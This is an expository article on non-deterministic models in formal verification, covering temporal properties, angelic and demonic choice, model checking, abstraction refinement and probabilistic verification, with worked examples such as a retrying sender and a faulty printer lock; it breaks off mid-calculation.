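# Non-determinism as a model of uncertainty in formal methods, and its limits for learned components

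## What is a non-deterministic model?

A non-deterministic model describes a system mathematically, allowing a state to have several possible successors without saying how likely each one is. Such models are the traditional way to handle uncertainty in formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies mathematically what a system should do and proves that a model of the system does it. A proof does not cover anything the real system can do that the model leaves out, so its usefulness depends a good deal on how the model treats what its builders do not know.

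### The verification question

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual verification task as having three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property P. A program called a verifier checks whether S satisfies P when it operates in E. The verifier outputs yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, an execution of the system that breaks the property.

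The environment is whatever the designers do not control, such as the network under a protocol or the hardware under a device driver. Seshia and colleagues note that in the classic successes of verification, engineers often did not know the environment but could usually treat it as a non-deterministic process with constraints on what it may do.

Some AI safety researchers now pose the question in the same form. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a verifier to certify that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The answer can be yes or no, but it can also take other forms, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

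### States, runs and two properties

A state is a snapshot of everything the model tracks. A transition system consists of a set of states, at least one of which is initial, and a relation that specifies which states can follow which. A run is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and in which each later state is a permitted successor of the one before. Protocols and operating systems have no natural end point, so verifiers usually work with infinite runs. A system that has finished its work stays in its last state, which is its own successor.

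Temporal logic is the usual language for stating properties of runs. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Two properties account for a large share of its use in practice. "An unsafe state is never reached" holds on a run if no state in the run is unsafe. "The goal is eventually reached" holds if the goal state appears at any point in the run. A model has either property only if all its runs have it.

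A finite part of a run is enough to refute the first property, because nothing that happens after the unsafe state can repair the failure. The second property can't be refuted this way as long as the goal can still come, so a counterexample may have to be an infinite run. In formal methods, "safety" refers only to properties that a finite part of a run can refute, and the eventual kind is called "liveness". Dalrymple and colleagues note in a footnote that they use "safety" more broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour.

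### A sender that retries

Consider a sender that has one message to pass on over an unreliable channel. The channel may deliver the message or lose it, and after a loss the sender tries again. The model has four states:

- *sending*: a copy of the message is in the channel;
- *lost*: the copy has vanished and the sender has noticed;
- *delivered*: the message has arrived;
- *abandoned*: the sender has given up.

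The four states can be drawn as circles, with arrows for the transitions. Two arrows leave *sending*, one to *delivered* and one to *lost*. One arrow leads from *lost* to *sending*. *Delivered* and *abandoned* each have a single outgoing arrow, which returns to the same state. No arrow leads to *abandoned* from another state, because this sender retries after every loss. The only non-deterministic state is *sending*, and its two arrows describe the channel, which is the environment. The arrow from *lost* to *sending* describes the sender, which is the system under test.

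Starting from *sending*, the model has these runs:

- *sending*, *delivered*, and *delivered* from then on;
- *sending*, *lost*, *sending*, *delivered*, and *delivered* from then on;
- the same with two losses before delivery, with three, and so on, one run for every finite number of losses;
- *sending*, *lost*, *sending*, *lost*, without end.

If *abandoned* is the unsafe state, the property "an unsafe state is never reached" holds, because no run contains *abandoned*. If *delivered* is the goal, the verifier rejects the property "every run reaches the goal", because the endless run never does, although all the others do. Engineers who find this objection pedantic can add a fairness assumption, which excludes infinite runs where a choice is available infinitely often but never taken. However, this assumption is a claim about the channel that the arrows do not contain.

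A design change that satisfies one of the two properties can violate the other. If the sender gives up after three losses, the states must also record the number of attempts, and only four runs are possible: delivery at the first, second or third attempt, or three losses followed by *abandoned*. Every run now ends, but the unsafe state has become reachable, with the three losses as the counterexample.

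### Three kinds of next-step rule

The retrying sender is non-deterministic because of the form of its next-step rule, the part of a model that specifies what can follow a given state. The table compares three forms of this rule, where X is the set of states.

| Next-step rule | Mathematical form | What follows *sending* | Suitable channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | each state in X has one successor in X | *delivered* | one that never loses a message |
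| Relation | each state in X has a set of successors in X | *delivered* or *lost* | one that may lose messages, at an unknown rate |
| Probability distribution | each state in X has a distribution over X | *delivered* with probability 0.9, *lost* with probability 0.1 | one with a measured loss rate of 10% |

*Nondeterministic Machines*, an unpublished draft by Floyd (1989), describes a program as a relation between each configuration of a machine and the next. The program is deterministic if this relation is a partial function, meaning that each configuration has at most one successor, and non-deterministic if a configuration may have more than one.

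We can recover the set of outcomes the relation allows from a probability distribution by keeping every outcome with probability above zero, a set called the support, but we can't recover the probabilities from the set. For example, a channel that loses one message in ten and a channel that loses nine in ten have the same two transitions, one for delivery and one for loss.

Current AI research mostly uses probability distributions. For example, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the simulated worlds in which developers train and test AI agents, defines the environment's transition function as a map from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. Markov decision processes use transition functions of this form, which leave the choice of action open and assign probabilities to the states that can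 result.

### Angelic choice: one good outcome suffices

Computer science began using relations as next-step rules through automata theory. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott (1959) studied machines that read a tape symbol by symbol and accept or reject it at the end. In an ordinary automaton, the table of moves is a function, so the current state and the symbol under the reading head determine the next state. Rabin and Scott then let each entry in the table be a set of states and called the result a nondeterministic automaton. They immediately added that it is "not a probabilistic machine". It accepts a tape if at least one sequence of choices ends in a designated final state, regardless of how the other sequences end.

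Floyd's draft gives the example of a machine with a single stack that has to recognise strings such as *abba*, whose second half is the first half reversed. The machine pushes each symbol onto the stack as it reads, and at some point switches to popping symbols off and comparing them with the input. The rule does not specify when to switch. Only a switch in the exact middle works, but the machine accepts a string if at least one possible run succeeds, so it does not need a way to find the middle.

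For finite automata, the extra freedom adds no power. Rabin and Scott proved that a deterministic automaton can always accept the same inputs by tracking the set of states the non-deterministic one could be in. They valued the non-deterministic version because it is often far smaller and easier to describe, since an automaton with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets.

Floyd carried the idea over to programming in a 1967 paper on non-deterministic algorithms. Cohen and Carton summarised the paper in a 1974 article, which is excerpted in *FORTRAN-based non-deterministic language*, an entry in HOPL, an online history of programming languages. Their example, taken from Floyd, is the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The programmer writes a program that *chooses* a row for the queen in each column, declares *failure* if the square is under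 attack, and declares *success* when all eight queens are placed, for example in rows 8, 4, 1, 3, 6, 2, 7, 5. Floyd showed how to translate such a program mechanically into an ordinary one. The translated program saves old values on a stack, and on failure it undoes its steps back to the last choice and tries another row.

Computer scientists call this reading of non-determinism angelic because it treats each choice as if a benevolent power had made it. It makes impossible machines easy to describe. Black's (2008) dictionary entry *nondeterministic algorithm*, for example, describes a constant-time search of an unordered list in which an oracle immediately returns the right position.

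### Demonic choice: every outcome must be acceptable

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, turned the reading round. A guarded command is a piece of program with a condition in front of it, the guard, and the computer may execute the piece only if the guard is true. If several guards are true at once, the computer executes an arbitrary one of the eligible pieces. Dijkstra's smallest example sets m to the larger of two numbers x and y:

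- if x ≥ y, set m to x;
- if y ≥ x, set m to y.

When x and y are equal, both guards are true and the program does not specify which command runs, but the result is correct either way. Dijkstra admitted to "a considerable mental resistance" before taking such programs seriously, because on the hardware of the time, if a program behaved differently on a second run, the machine was usually broken.

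Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a program for a desired result R as the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which the program is guaranteed to finish with R true. For a set of guarded commands, this requires that at least one guard is true and that *every* command with a true guard leads to R.

Dijkstra also identified an algebraic law that non-deterministic programs break. If a deterministic program guarantees "A or B" from some starting state, then it guarantees A from that state or it guarantees B. This fails for the retrying sender because it has a choice of next state. One step from *sending* is certain to end in *delivered* or *lost*, but neither outcome is certain on its own.

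Misra's *Demonic Nondeterminacy* (2003), a tribute to Dijkstra, clearly explains the difference between angelic and demonic choice. A program's possible executions form a tree, with a branch for each choice and a leaf for each way of finishing. Under angelic choice, the machine always picks branches that lead to a good leaf if there is one. Under demonic choice, the programmer assumes that the machine will always take the worst branch, so the program is correct only if every leaf is good. Misra at first thought demonic choice was "complete madness", but Tony Hoare's lectures on processes that exchange messages changed Misra's mind. Such a process may wait for a message from any of several others, and it must produce the right output whichever message it receives.

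The two readings give opposite verdicts on the same model of the sender. One run reaches *delivered* and another does not, so the message can arrive but is not guaranteed to. When a verifier treats the environment as non-deterministic, it checks whether the message must arrive.

### The first model checkers

Verification by hand was slow, and in the early 1980s two groups independently developed model checking, which automates it. A program searches the whole state graph of a finite system to check whether the system satisfies a temporal-logic formula. The founding papers are *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982) and *Specification and verification of concurrent systems in CESAR* (Queille and Sifakis, 1982).

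The checker tests the retrying sender with two searches, neither of which uses probabilities. To test whether an unsafe state is ever reached, it starts with *sending*, adds its successors *lost* and *delivered*, then adds their successors, and stops when nothing new appears. The unsafe state, *abandoned*, is not in the collection, so the property holds. To test whether the goal is eventually reached, the checker removes *delivered* and looks for a cycle among the remaining reachable states. It finds one between *sending* and *lost* and prints it as the counterexample.

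In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave a verification procedure whose running time grows linearly with the size of the formula and with the size of the state graph, and showed how to adapt it to fairness. One of their test cases, the Alternating Bit Protocol, closely resembles the retrying sender. It resends each message, with a one-bit label, until the matching acknowledgement comes back. The early checkers could handle a few thousand states.

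### Two meanings of one word

In formal methods, "non-deterministic" describes a model that lists possible successors without giving their likelihoods. Much writing about AI uses the same word for output that varies from run to run, even though how often each output occurs has often been measured. Statisticians would call such output random.

A recent example is *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), which is about tracing a language model's answers back to the passages that support them. The researchers collected 50 outputs for each test case and counted how many were identical. They report that "non-deterministic outputs" occur about 1% to 7% of the time, and that more than 99% of outputs are "deterministic" once a second model has judged which answers are equivalent. These percentages make no sense as degrees of determinism in the older vocabulary, where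 a state has either one successor or several, and a non-deterministic model leaves out frequencies such as 1%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise uses "nondeterminism" for a measured quantity, the variation in the probabilities that a language model assigns to the next word or word fragment. This variation is considerable for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1.

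*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses the term more carefully. It separates the deliberate randomness of sampling, in which a model's next word is drawn from a distribution, from "system-level nondeterminism", which arises because computers round numbers and run many calculations in parallel. System-level nondeterminism can change an answer even after the user has turned off random sampling. The distinction is useful, but it sorts variation by cause, and the formal term does not depend on cause. An engineer who knows only that rounding may lead to either of two answers can write down a set of two outcomes, while another who has run the same prompt ten thousand times can write down a distribution for the same machine.

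Readers who come from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, may also misunderstand the word. nLab's *nondeterministic computation*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, first defines the term broadly as a computation whose outcome depends on something not fixed in advance. It then warns that in complexity theory the term refers to the shortest path by which a machine could arrive at the desired result. This is the angelic sense of non-determinism, which the N in the complexity class NP stands for.

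## Why did formal methods represent uncertainty by sets of possibilities?

People who build a formal model nearly always lack some fact about the system. Often they can list the possibilities but have no basis for saying how likely each one is, and a set lets them record the possibilities without assigning probabilities. Formal methods used sets because a proof that covers every possibility holds whichever one is real.

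### Four sources of non-determinism

The missing fact may be about the program's environment. *Correctly Communicating Software* (2024), a work on programs that exchange messages, uses non-deterministic choice to model users and internet connections that might fail. In one example, a process offers two branches, *left* and *right*, and a second process selects one, but nothing in the model determines which. If we rename the branches *confirm* and *cancel*, the second process can represent a customer at a ticket machine, and the machine has to behave correctly whichever the customer chooses.

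The order of events is often unknown too. When two processes run in parallel, their relative speed depends on the hardware and on whatever else the computer is doing. *Causality in concurrent systems* (2013) explains that standard models allow only one action at a time, as on a computer with a single processor. They treat "A and B in parallel" as an arbitrary choice between A before B and B before A. If A sets x to 1 and B sets x to 2, then x ends up as 2 in the first order and 1 in the second. The number of possible orders grows quickly. Two processes with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and two with ten steps each in 184,756. These models can't capture some properties that depend on whether two actions overlap or merely happen in either order, so researchers have developed other models for those.

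A specification can also leave a detail to the implementer. The C standard does not fix the order of evaluation of the two calls in f() + g(). If f prints "a" and g prints "b", the program may print "ab" with one compiler and "ba" with another, and both results conform. Kamburjan and Wasser (2022), in *The Right Kind of Non-Determinism*, translate such C programs into a model of concurrent objects, where each non-deterministic choice corresponds to one possible evaluation order. A proof about the model then holds for every possible order.

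Finally, modellers deliberately remove detail to keep the model small, which they call abstraction. For example, a program might count down from 1,000 to zero and then stop, while the model records only whether the counter is *positive* or *zero*. Subtracting one from a positive counter may leave it positive or bring it to zero, so *positive* has two successors. The program is deterministic, and the choice exists only because the model omits the counter's exact value.

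A verifier conveniently treats all four the same way, but a reader can't tell from the arrows alone where a choice comes from. This matters when somebody wants to change the model, because engineers can settle a choice that the specification left to them but can't decide what a customer will press.

### Why a proof about the model applies to the system

A model M over-approximates a real system S if every run of S is also a run of M. M may also have runs that S cannot produce. The central result, which follows directly from the definition, is that any property that holds on every run of M also holds on every run of S.

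The work lies in establishing the premise. Nobody can compare infinitely many runs one by one, so the usual method compares single steps. Suppose a function h assigns to each state s of the system a state h(s) of the model. For the countdown, h sends the number 0 to *zero* and every other number to *positive*. Three conditions are enough:

- h sends every initial state of S to an initial state of M;
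- whenever S can step from s to t, M can step from h(s) to h(t);
- s and h(s) agree on every fact that the property mentions, such as whether the state is unsafe.

Any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the system corresponds to a run h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … of the model, because h(s₀) is an initial state of the model by the first condition, and each h(sᵢ₊₁) is a permitted successor of h(sᵢ) by the second. The property holds on the model's run. By the third condition, the two runs agree on everything the property depends on, so the property also holds on the system's run.

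The result holds only for properties of all runs. A proof that *some* run of the model reaches the goal does not show that the system can reach it, because the successful run may be one that the system cannot produce. A fairness assumption removes runs from the model, so engineers who add one have to argue separately that the real system never produces those runs.

However, a property can hold on every run of the system and still fail in the model. The countdown always reaches zero after 1,000 steps, but the model has a run that stays in *positive* forever. A verifier that checks whether the counter always reaches zero will report this run as a failure. The run is a spurious counterexample, meaning that the over-approximate model allows it but the real system cannot produce it.

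So a yes from the verifier settles the question for the system, but a no has to be investigated, because the violation may exist only in the model. If the model is too loose, there are always more violations to investigate. A model in which any state can follow any other over-approximates every system with those states, but it can be used to prove almost nothing about them. A model of road traffic in which other cars may do anything is nearly as loose.

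### Removing a spurious counterexample

*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated the investigation and used its result to improve the model. The journal version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, explains that engineers had typically chosen by hand what to leave out of a model, which took much creativity and insight. Lecture slides from MIT also credit the idea to Kurshan and colleagues in 1993 and to Ball and Rajamani in 2001.

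A device driver, the program through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware, makes a good example. Suppose a driver has to hold a lock while it looks at a shared queue of requests, and runs this loop:

1. Take the lock.
2. Copy the number *count* into *old*.
3. If a request is waiting, release the lock, handle the request and add one to *count*.
4. If *count* differs from *old*, go back to line 1. Otherwise release the lock and stop.

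The driver must never take a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. A programmer can see after some thought that it obeys both rules. The verifier establishes this through an iterative procedure, which RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Static Program Analysis* (2011) show as a flow chart.

It starts with a coarse model, which here records only the current line and whether the driver holds the lock. The model omits the two numbers, so line 4 can always either go back to line 1 or release the lock and stop. The verifier searches this model and finds a violation in which the driver takes the lock, finds no request waiting, goes from line 4 back to line 1 and takes the lock again.

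Next the verifier replays that path in the actual program. Line 2 makes *count* equal to *old*. No request was waiting, so line 3 changes nothing and the two numbers are still equal at line 4. The program can't go back to line 1, so the counterexample is spurious. If the replay had succeeded, the verifier would have reported a real bug and stopped.

The replay failed at the comparison of *count* with *old*, so the verifier adds that comparison to the model as a single true-or-false fact and searches again. Line 2 makes the fact true, and handling a request makes it false. The driver can now reach line 4 in only two ways. If it holds the lock, the numbers are equal, and it releases the lock and stops. If it has released the lock, the numbers differ, and it goes back and takes the lock again. Both are correct, so the verifier has proved the property in the new model. By the result above, the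 property also holds for the driver, however large *count* becomes.

According to the RWTH Aachen slides, every such tool has to decide whether a counterexample is real and, if it is not, extract the new fact from it. Both were easy here, but in a large program the replay may be a hard mathematical problem, and a badly chosen fact may remove one spurious run and leave many similar ones. The loop must end for a finite system, because at worst the model regains all the detail of the original, but it may run forever for a program with unbounded data.

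In the conference version, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke and colleagues report trying their tool on a large Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches. A latch stores one bit, so 500 of them have 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of values, roughly a 1 followed by 150 zeros. Searching the unabstracted states one at a time would be infeasible.

### From specification to program

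Engineers also use the inclusion of runs in the other direction, to get from a specification to a program. A program refines a specification if the specification allows every run of the program. Anything proved about all runs of the specification then holds for the program. (In the previous method, "refinement" means adding detail to a model. In both cases, the refined version has fewer runs.)

Dijkstra's weakest preconditions give a rule for this. A demonic choice between two programs P and Q guarantees a result R exactly when P guarantees R and Q guarantees R. If wp(P, R) stands for the weakest precondition of P for R, and ⊓ for demonic choice, the rule is

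wp(P ⊓ Q, R) = wp(P, R) and wp(Q, R).

This follows from Dijkstra's definition for guarded commands. If P and Q each have a guard that is always true, then at least one guard is true, as the definition requires. Both commands are eligible, so both must lead to R.

Suppose P adds 1 to x, Q adds 2, and R is the condition x ≤ 5. P guarantees R if x starts at 4 or less, and Q does if x starts at 3 or less, so a program that may do either guarantees R only if x starts at 3 or less. If an implementer keeps only P, that guarantee still holds and extends to 4 or less. In general, removing an option never destroys a guarantee, provided at least one option remains.

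One of Dijkstra's examples shows why a refinement may remove choices only if at least one remains. The program finds a position k at which a list has its largest value. At each new position j, it may keep k if the value at j is no larger than the value at k, and may move k to j if the value at j is no smaller. When the values are equal, it may do either, so for the list 3, 7, 5, 7 it may correctly end at the second or the fourth position. An implementer who wants the first maximum can change "no smaller" to "larger", and one who wants the last can change "no larger" to "smaller". If an implementer makes both changes, no guard is true for equal values and the program aborts. This violates Dijkstra's requirement that at least one guard be true. Without that requirement, a program that did nothing would count as a refinement of every specification, since it would have no bad runs.

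Programmers can use the same calculus to verify each part of a program separately. For two programs in sequence, Dijkstra works backwards from the final requirement, so the first program must guarantee the weakest precondition of the second. For example, if the choice between P and Q is followed by a step that doubles x, and the final requirement is x ≤ 10, then the choice must guarantee x ≤ 5. This is the case we have just calculated.

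Work on parallel components can be divided in a similar way. Engineers can verify the retrying sender once, against a channel that may deliver or lose each message. Every property they proved for all runs still holds when they connect the sender to any real channel that only delivers or loses messages. The maker of the channel needs to check only that it does nothing else, such as deliver a corrupted message as if it were intact.

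### A lock that passes its tests

Two processes, A and B, share a printer and must never use it at the same time. A shared variable, *lock*, is *free* or *taken*, and each process repeats three steps:

1. check *lock*, and go on only if it is free;
2. set *lock* to taken and start printing;
3. finish printing and set *lock* to free.

A tester who runs the two processes will usually see nothing wrong. A checks the lock, takes it and prints, while B finds it taken and waits for A to finish. The fault occurs when B checks the lock between A's steps 1 and 2, a gap that may last a few billionths of a second on a modern processor. If this happens once in every million rounds, a test of a thousand rounds has a 99.9% chance of passing. Even if a test does reveal the fault, the next one will probably not reproduce it, and the programmer may well conclude that the printer was at fault.

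A model checker looks at the states instead. A state consists of the next step of A, the next step of B and the value of *lock*, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The checker starts where both processes are about to check a free lock and adds successors level by level:

| Steps taken | New states | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | both about to check |
| 1 | 2 | one has found the lock free |
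| 2 | 3 | one is printing, or both have found the lock free |
| 3 | 2 | one is printing and the other has already found the lock free |
| 4 | 1 | both are printing |

The ninth state is the unsafe one, and the checker prints the path to it: A checks, B checks, A takes the lock, B takes the lock. The programmer can see the cause in these four steps. To fix it, the programmer merges checking and taking the lock into one step that nothing can interrupt, and processors have a special instruction for this. The repaired model has only three reachable states: neither process is printing, A is printing, or B is printing. The checker searches all three and finds no violation, which proves that the two processes never print at the same time.

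The checker's result did not depend on how often B's check falls into the gap. In the faulty version, one possible run was enough to refute the property. In the repaired version, no run violates the property, so the probability of a violation is zero under any distribution over the runs in the model. The same proof therefore covers a fast processor, a slow one and one under heavy load, whereas estimating the failure rate would have required measurements on each.

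Sets of possibilities also suit cases where somebody is trying to cause the failure. An attacker who knows about the gap will aim for it, so the failure's frequency in ordinary use doesn't predict how often it will occur under attack.

### Where the method has worked

Some of the best-known early successes were in hardware. In a computer with several processors, each processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one processor changes a value, the others must not use their old copies, so the processors exchange messages under a cache-coherence protocol. The rules for each processor are short, but the messages can arrive in a great many orders. In 1992 Clarke and students at Carnegie Mellon University modelled the cache-coherence protocol of Futurebus+, an industry standard for connecting processors to memory, and found several errors its designers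 had missed.

The main success in software was checking device drivers. Ball and Rajamani at Microsoft built SLAM, a tool that applied counterexample-guided refinement to Windows drivers. It checked whether drivers followed rules for calling the operating system, such as the locking rule above, and modeled the operating system's replies as non-deterministic. Microsoft later built SLAM into its Static Driver Verifier, a tool for companies that write drivers.

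In October 2026 the method reached a much larger body of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crashes it, and Claude turned each test into a statement about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB.

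The non-determinism here is in the input. The number of possible inputs below that bound has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzz test could try a noticeable fraction of them. Claude wrote logical arguments that apply to every input at once, rather than searching through the inputs, and Rocq, a program that checks proofs, confirmed each step. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with some 600,000 lines in a typical proof. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which few testers would think to try. Claude fixed bugs that it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

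These results depend on the statement being proved as well as on the proof. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times report on the companies that build such tools, Metz points out that someone must first write down how an application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that happens once people use it. The fuzz tests supplied a ready-made but narrow specification, since a library that never crashes may still compute the wrong answer.

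The proofs also depend on the model of the machine. Anthropic's model covers single-threaded programs, with all their library code built in, on RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a first proof for the more common x86 family. The proof covers every run of one small program from the moment Linux starts it. x86 code is harder to verify, even for a routine that compares two pieces of text. The version Leip had to analyse has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, against 14 and 4 in a RISC-V version.

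Leip lists the assumptions behind the x86 proof, including that the program runs on the specific processor model the team used, that nothing outside interferes with the program, and that Linux never refuses its requests for memory. Each assumption removes runs from the formal model. On a computer that has run out of memory, the real program has runs that the formal model lacks, so the model is no longer an over-approximation and the proof does not apply.

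## What can a list of possible successors not express?

A list of possible successors leaves out how often each one occurs. This is harmless if a property holds on every run, but if the property fails on some runs, whether the failure matters often depends on those frequencies.

### Two channels with the same model

Suppose the retrying sender uses a good channel, which loses each copy of the message with probability 0.1, independently of earlier copies. A bad channel would instead lose each copy with probability 0.999. Both channels can deliver or lose a copy, so *sending* has the same two successors either way. The two models have the same states and arrows, and therefore the same runs, so any temporal property that holds with one channel also holds with the other.

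A user would notice the difference at once:

| | Good channel | Bad channel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing a copy | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| Average number of transmissions until delivery | 1.11 | 1,000 |
| Probability that the first three copies are all lost | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Possible successors of *sending* | *delivered*, *lost* | *delivered*, *lost* |
| Does every run reach *delivered*? | no | no |

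If the sender gives up after three losses, it abandons one message in a thousand on the good channel and nearly every message on the bad one, but the verifier prints the same counterexample for both channels.

Every loss probability strictly between 0 and 1 gives *sending* the same support, or set of possible outcomes, so anything a verifier computes from that set is the same for all of these probabilities. Using the set alone, a verifier cannot distinguish a channel that loses one copy in a trillion from one that loses 99.9% of them, though it can distinguish either from a channel that never loses any.

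### Small risks over many steps

If a system fails with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, it survives n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the two processes in the faulty printer lock collide once in every million rounds on average. The probability of at least one collision is then 0.1% over a thousand rounds, 63% over a million and 99.995% over ten million. A machine that runs a thousand rounds a second completes ten million in less than three hours.

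The model checker's answer is the same for a machine that runs for a second and one that runs for ten years. That is enough for a programmer who can repair the lock, but someone who can only make the failure rarer needs a target rate, and the model doesn't include one. To keep the risk over ten million rounds below 1%, the collision rate has to fall to about one in a billion per round.

The formula requires failures to be independent. If failures tend to cluster, the risk of at least one is lower than the formula gives, and if one failure makes others less likely, it is higher. The risk never exceeds n × p, however the failures depend on each other.

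### Redundancy

Engineers often install several copies of an unreliable part. Suppose a vehicle has three sensors that each report whether there is an obstacle ahead. Each one errs with probability 0.01, and the vehicle goes by the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

The first term covers the three ways exactly two sensors can err, and the last covers an error by all three. The majority errs about 1/34 as often as a single sensor.

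Dependence between errors can eliminate this gain or even make the majority less reliable than a single sensor. If all three sensors err together in fog and never otherwise, the majority is wrong with probability 0.01, the same as one sensor. Suppose instead that exactly two sensors err whenever any do, and that each of the three possible pairs errs with probability 0.005. Each sensor belongs to two pairs, so it still errs with probability 0.01, but the majority is wrong with probability 0.015. No other pattern of errors is worse, because the sensors make 0.03 errors per reading on average and a wrong majority requires at least two errors.

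In the non-deterministic model, each of the three sensors may be right or wrong, and the majority is wrong in four of the eight combinations. The verifier therefore reports that the vehicle may miss an obstacle. This result gives no reason to install more than one sensor, because it would be the same with one sensor or with 101, since 51 of them may err at once.

Engineers usually handle this by assuming that at most one sensor errs at a time. The verifier can then prove that the majority is always right, and the proof is useful because it also covers the program that counts the votes. But the assumption fails with a probability between 0 and 0.015, depending on how the errors are related. Neither the model nor the individual error rates determine this probability, so estimating it requires data on how often the sensors err together.

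### Secrets that a refinement gives away

Non-determinism doesn't guarantee unpredictability either. A program that always outputs 0000 refines the specification "output any four-digit code", because an implementer may remove choices as long as one remains. Researchers call this problem the Refinement Paradox. Morgan describes its smallest form, in which an implementer following the classical rules may replace a secret that has two possible values with one that has only one.

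The classical refinement rules preserve every property that holds on each run, such as the output having four digits. Unpredictability depends on which runs are possible. A run that outputs 0000 looks the same whether the program drew the code at random or always outputs 0000. The difference is whether other runs could have happened, and refinement removes those other runs.

An implementer can also make the remaining choice depend on something confidential. *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying that processors do not leak secrets, gives the example of interrupts, which are signals that make a processor break off its current work. A specification may let the processor take an interrupt at any of several points. A processor that takes it immediately if and only if a secret bit is set never does anything forbidden, but anyone who can observe the timing learns the bit. *Granite* therefore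 calls for specifications that leave the choice open but require it to be independent of secrets. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) is stricter and does not allow non-determinism that an observer can see. It argues that this is not very limiting in practice, since researchers have verified real systems under such a restriction, including the operating-system kernel seL4.

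*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) objects that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement is supposed to preserve the properties that a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. This is logically right, but a customer who takes "any four-digit code" to mean a randomly chosen code will still be disappointed by an implementation that always returns the same one.

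Adding probabilities to the specification solves this problem. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) uses a language that adds probabilistic choice to Dijkstra's guarded commands, and points out that an implementer cannot refine a probabilistic choice away. A refinement can raise the probability of a desired result but not lower it. If the specification gives each code a probability of 1/10,000, an attacker with one guess fails with probability 0.9999. A program that always outputs 0000 lowers that probability to 0 for an attacker who guesses 0000, so it is not a refinement. The designer imposes the equal probabilities as a requirement on the program, rather than assuming them about an unknown channel.

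### What fairness recovers

People who prefer to work without probabilities can reply that fairness assumptions recover what matters. A fairness assumption rules out the run in which the sender retries forever and never takes the arrow to *delivered*, so the verifier now accepts the property "every run reaches the goal".

Calculating with probabilities gives the same result. For any loss probability p below 1, the probability of n losses in a row is pⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so the endless run has probability 0 on both channels. Even on the bad channel, 10,000 losses in a row have a probability of only about 0.00005.

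The agreement holds beyond this example. A Markov chain is a transition system in which each state has one probability distribution over its successors. In a finite chain, for all the properties that verifiers usually check, whether a property holds with probability 1 depends only on which successors have nonzero probability. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, treat it as well known that the exact probabilities do not matter here.

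The reason lies in groups of states that a run cannot leave. Call a group a trap if no arrow leads out of it and each of its states can reach all the others. In the retrying sender, *delivered* is a trap by itself. The argument has three steps:

1. In a chain with N states, every state has a path of at most N steps into some trap. There are finitely many states, so some number ε above zero is a lower bound on the probability of entering a trap within N steps, wherever the run is.
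2. The probability of staying outside all traps for k × N steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. With probability 1, the run enters a trap.
3. The same reasoning inside the trap shows that the run visits each of its states infinitely often, again with probability 1.

The arrows alone determine where the traps are and which of them a run can reach. For example, "the goal is visited again and again" has probability 1 exactly when every reachable trap contains a goal state. The result covers all omega-regular properties, which are those a finite automaton can check as it reads an infinite run. They include every property that temporal logic can build from "always", "eventually" and "until".

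*Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) gave an early algorithm for such questions, which also covers programs where a scheduler makes some of the choices. Its running time was triply exponential in the size of the formula. For programs without a scheduler, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis reduced this to a single exponential, with running time linear in the size of the program. Their algorithm sorts states by whether the property has probability 1, probability 0, or something in between when the program starts from that state.

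The sender that gives up after three losses shows what this sorting can and can't do. The property is that the message eventually arrives. *Delivered* has probability 1 and *abandoned* has probability 0. The initial state can reach both traps, so it lies in between, and the arrows give no further information. To get the actual value, the algorithm solves a system of linear equations. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities of delivery just before the first, second and third attempt, the equations are

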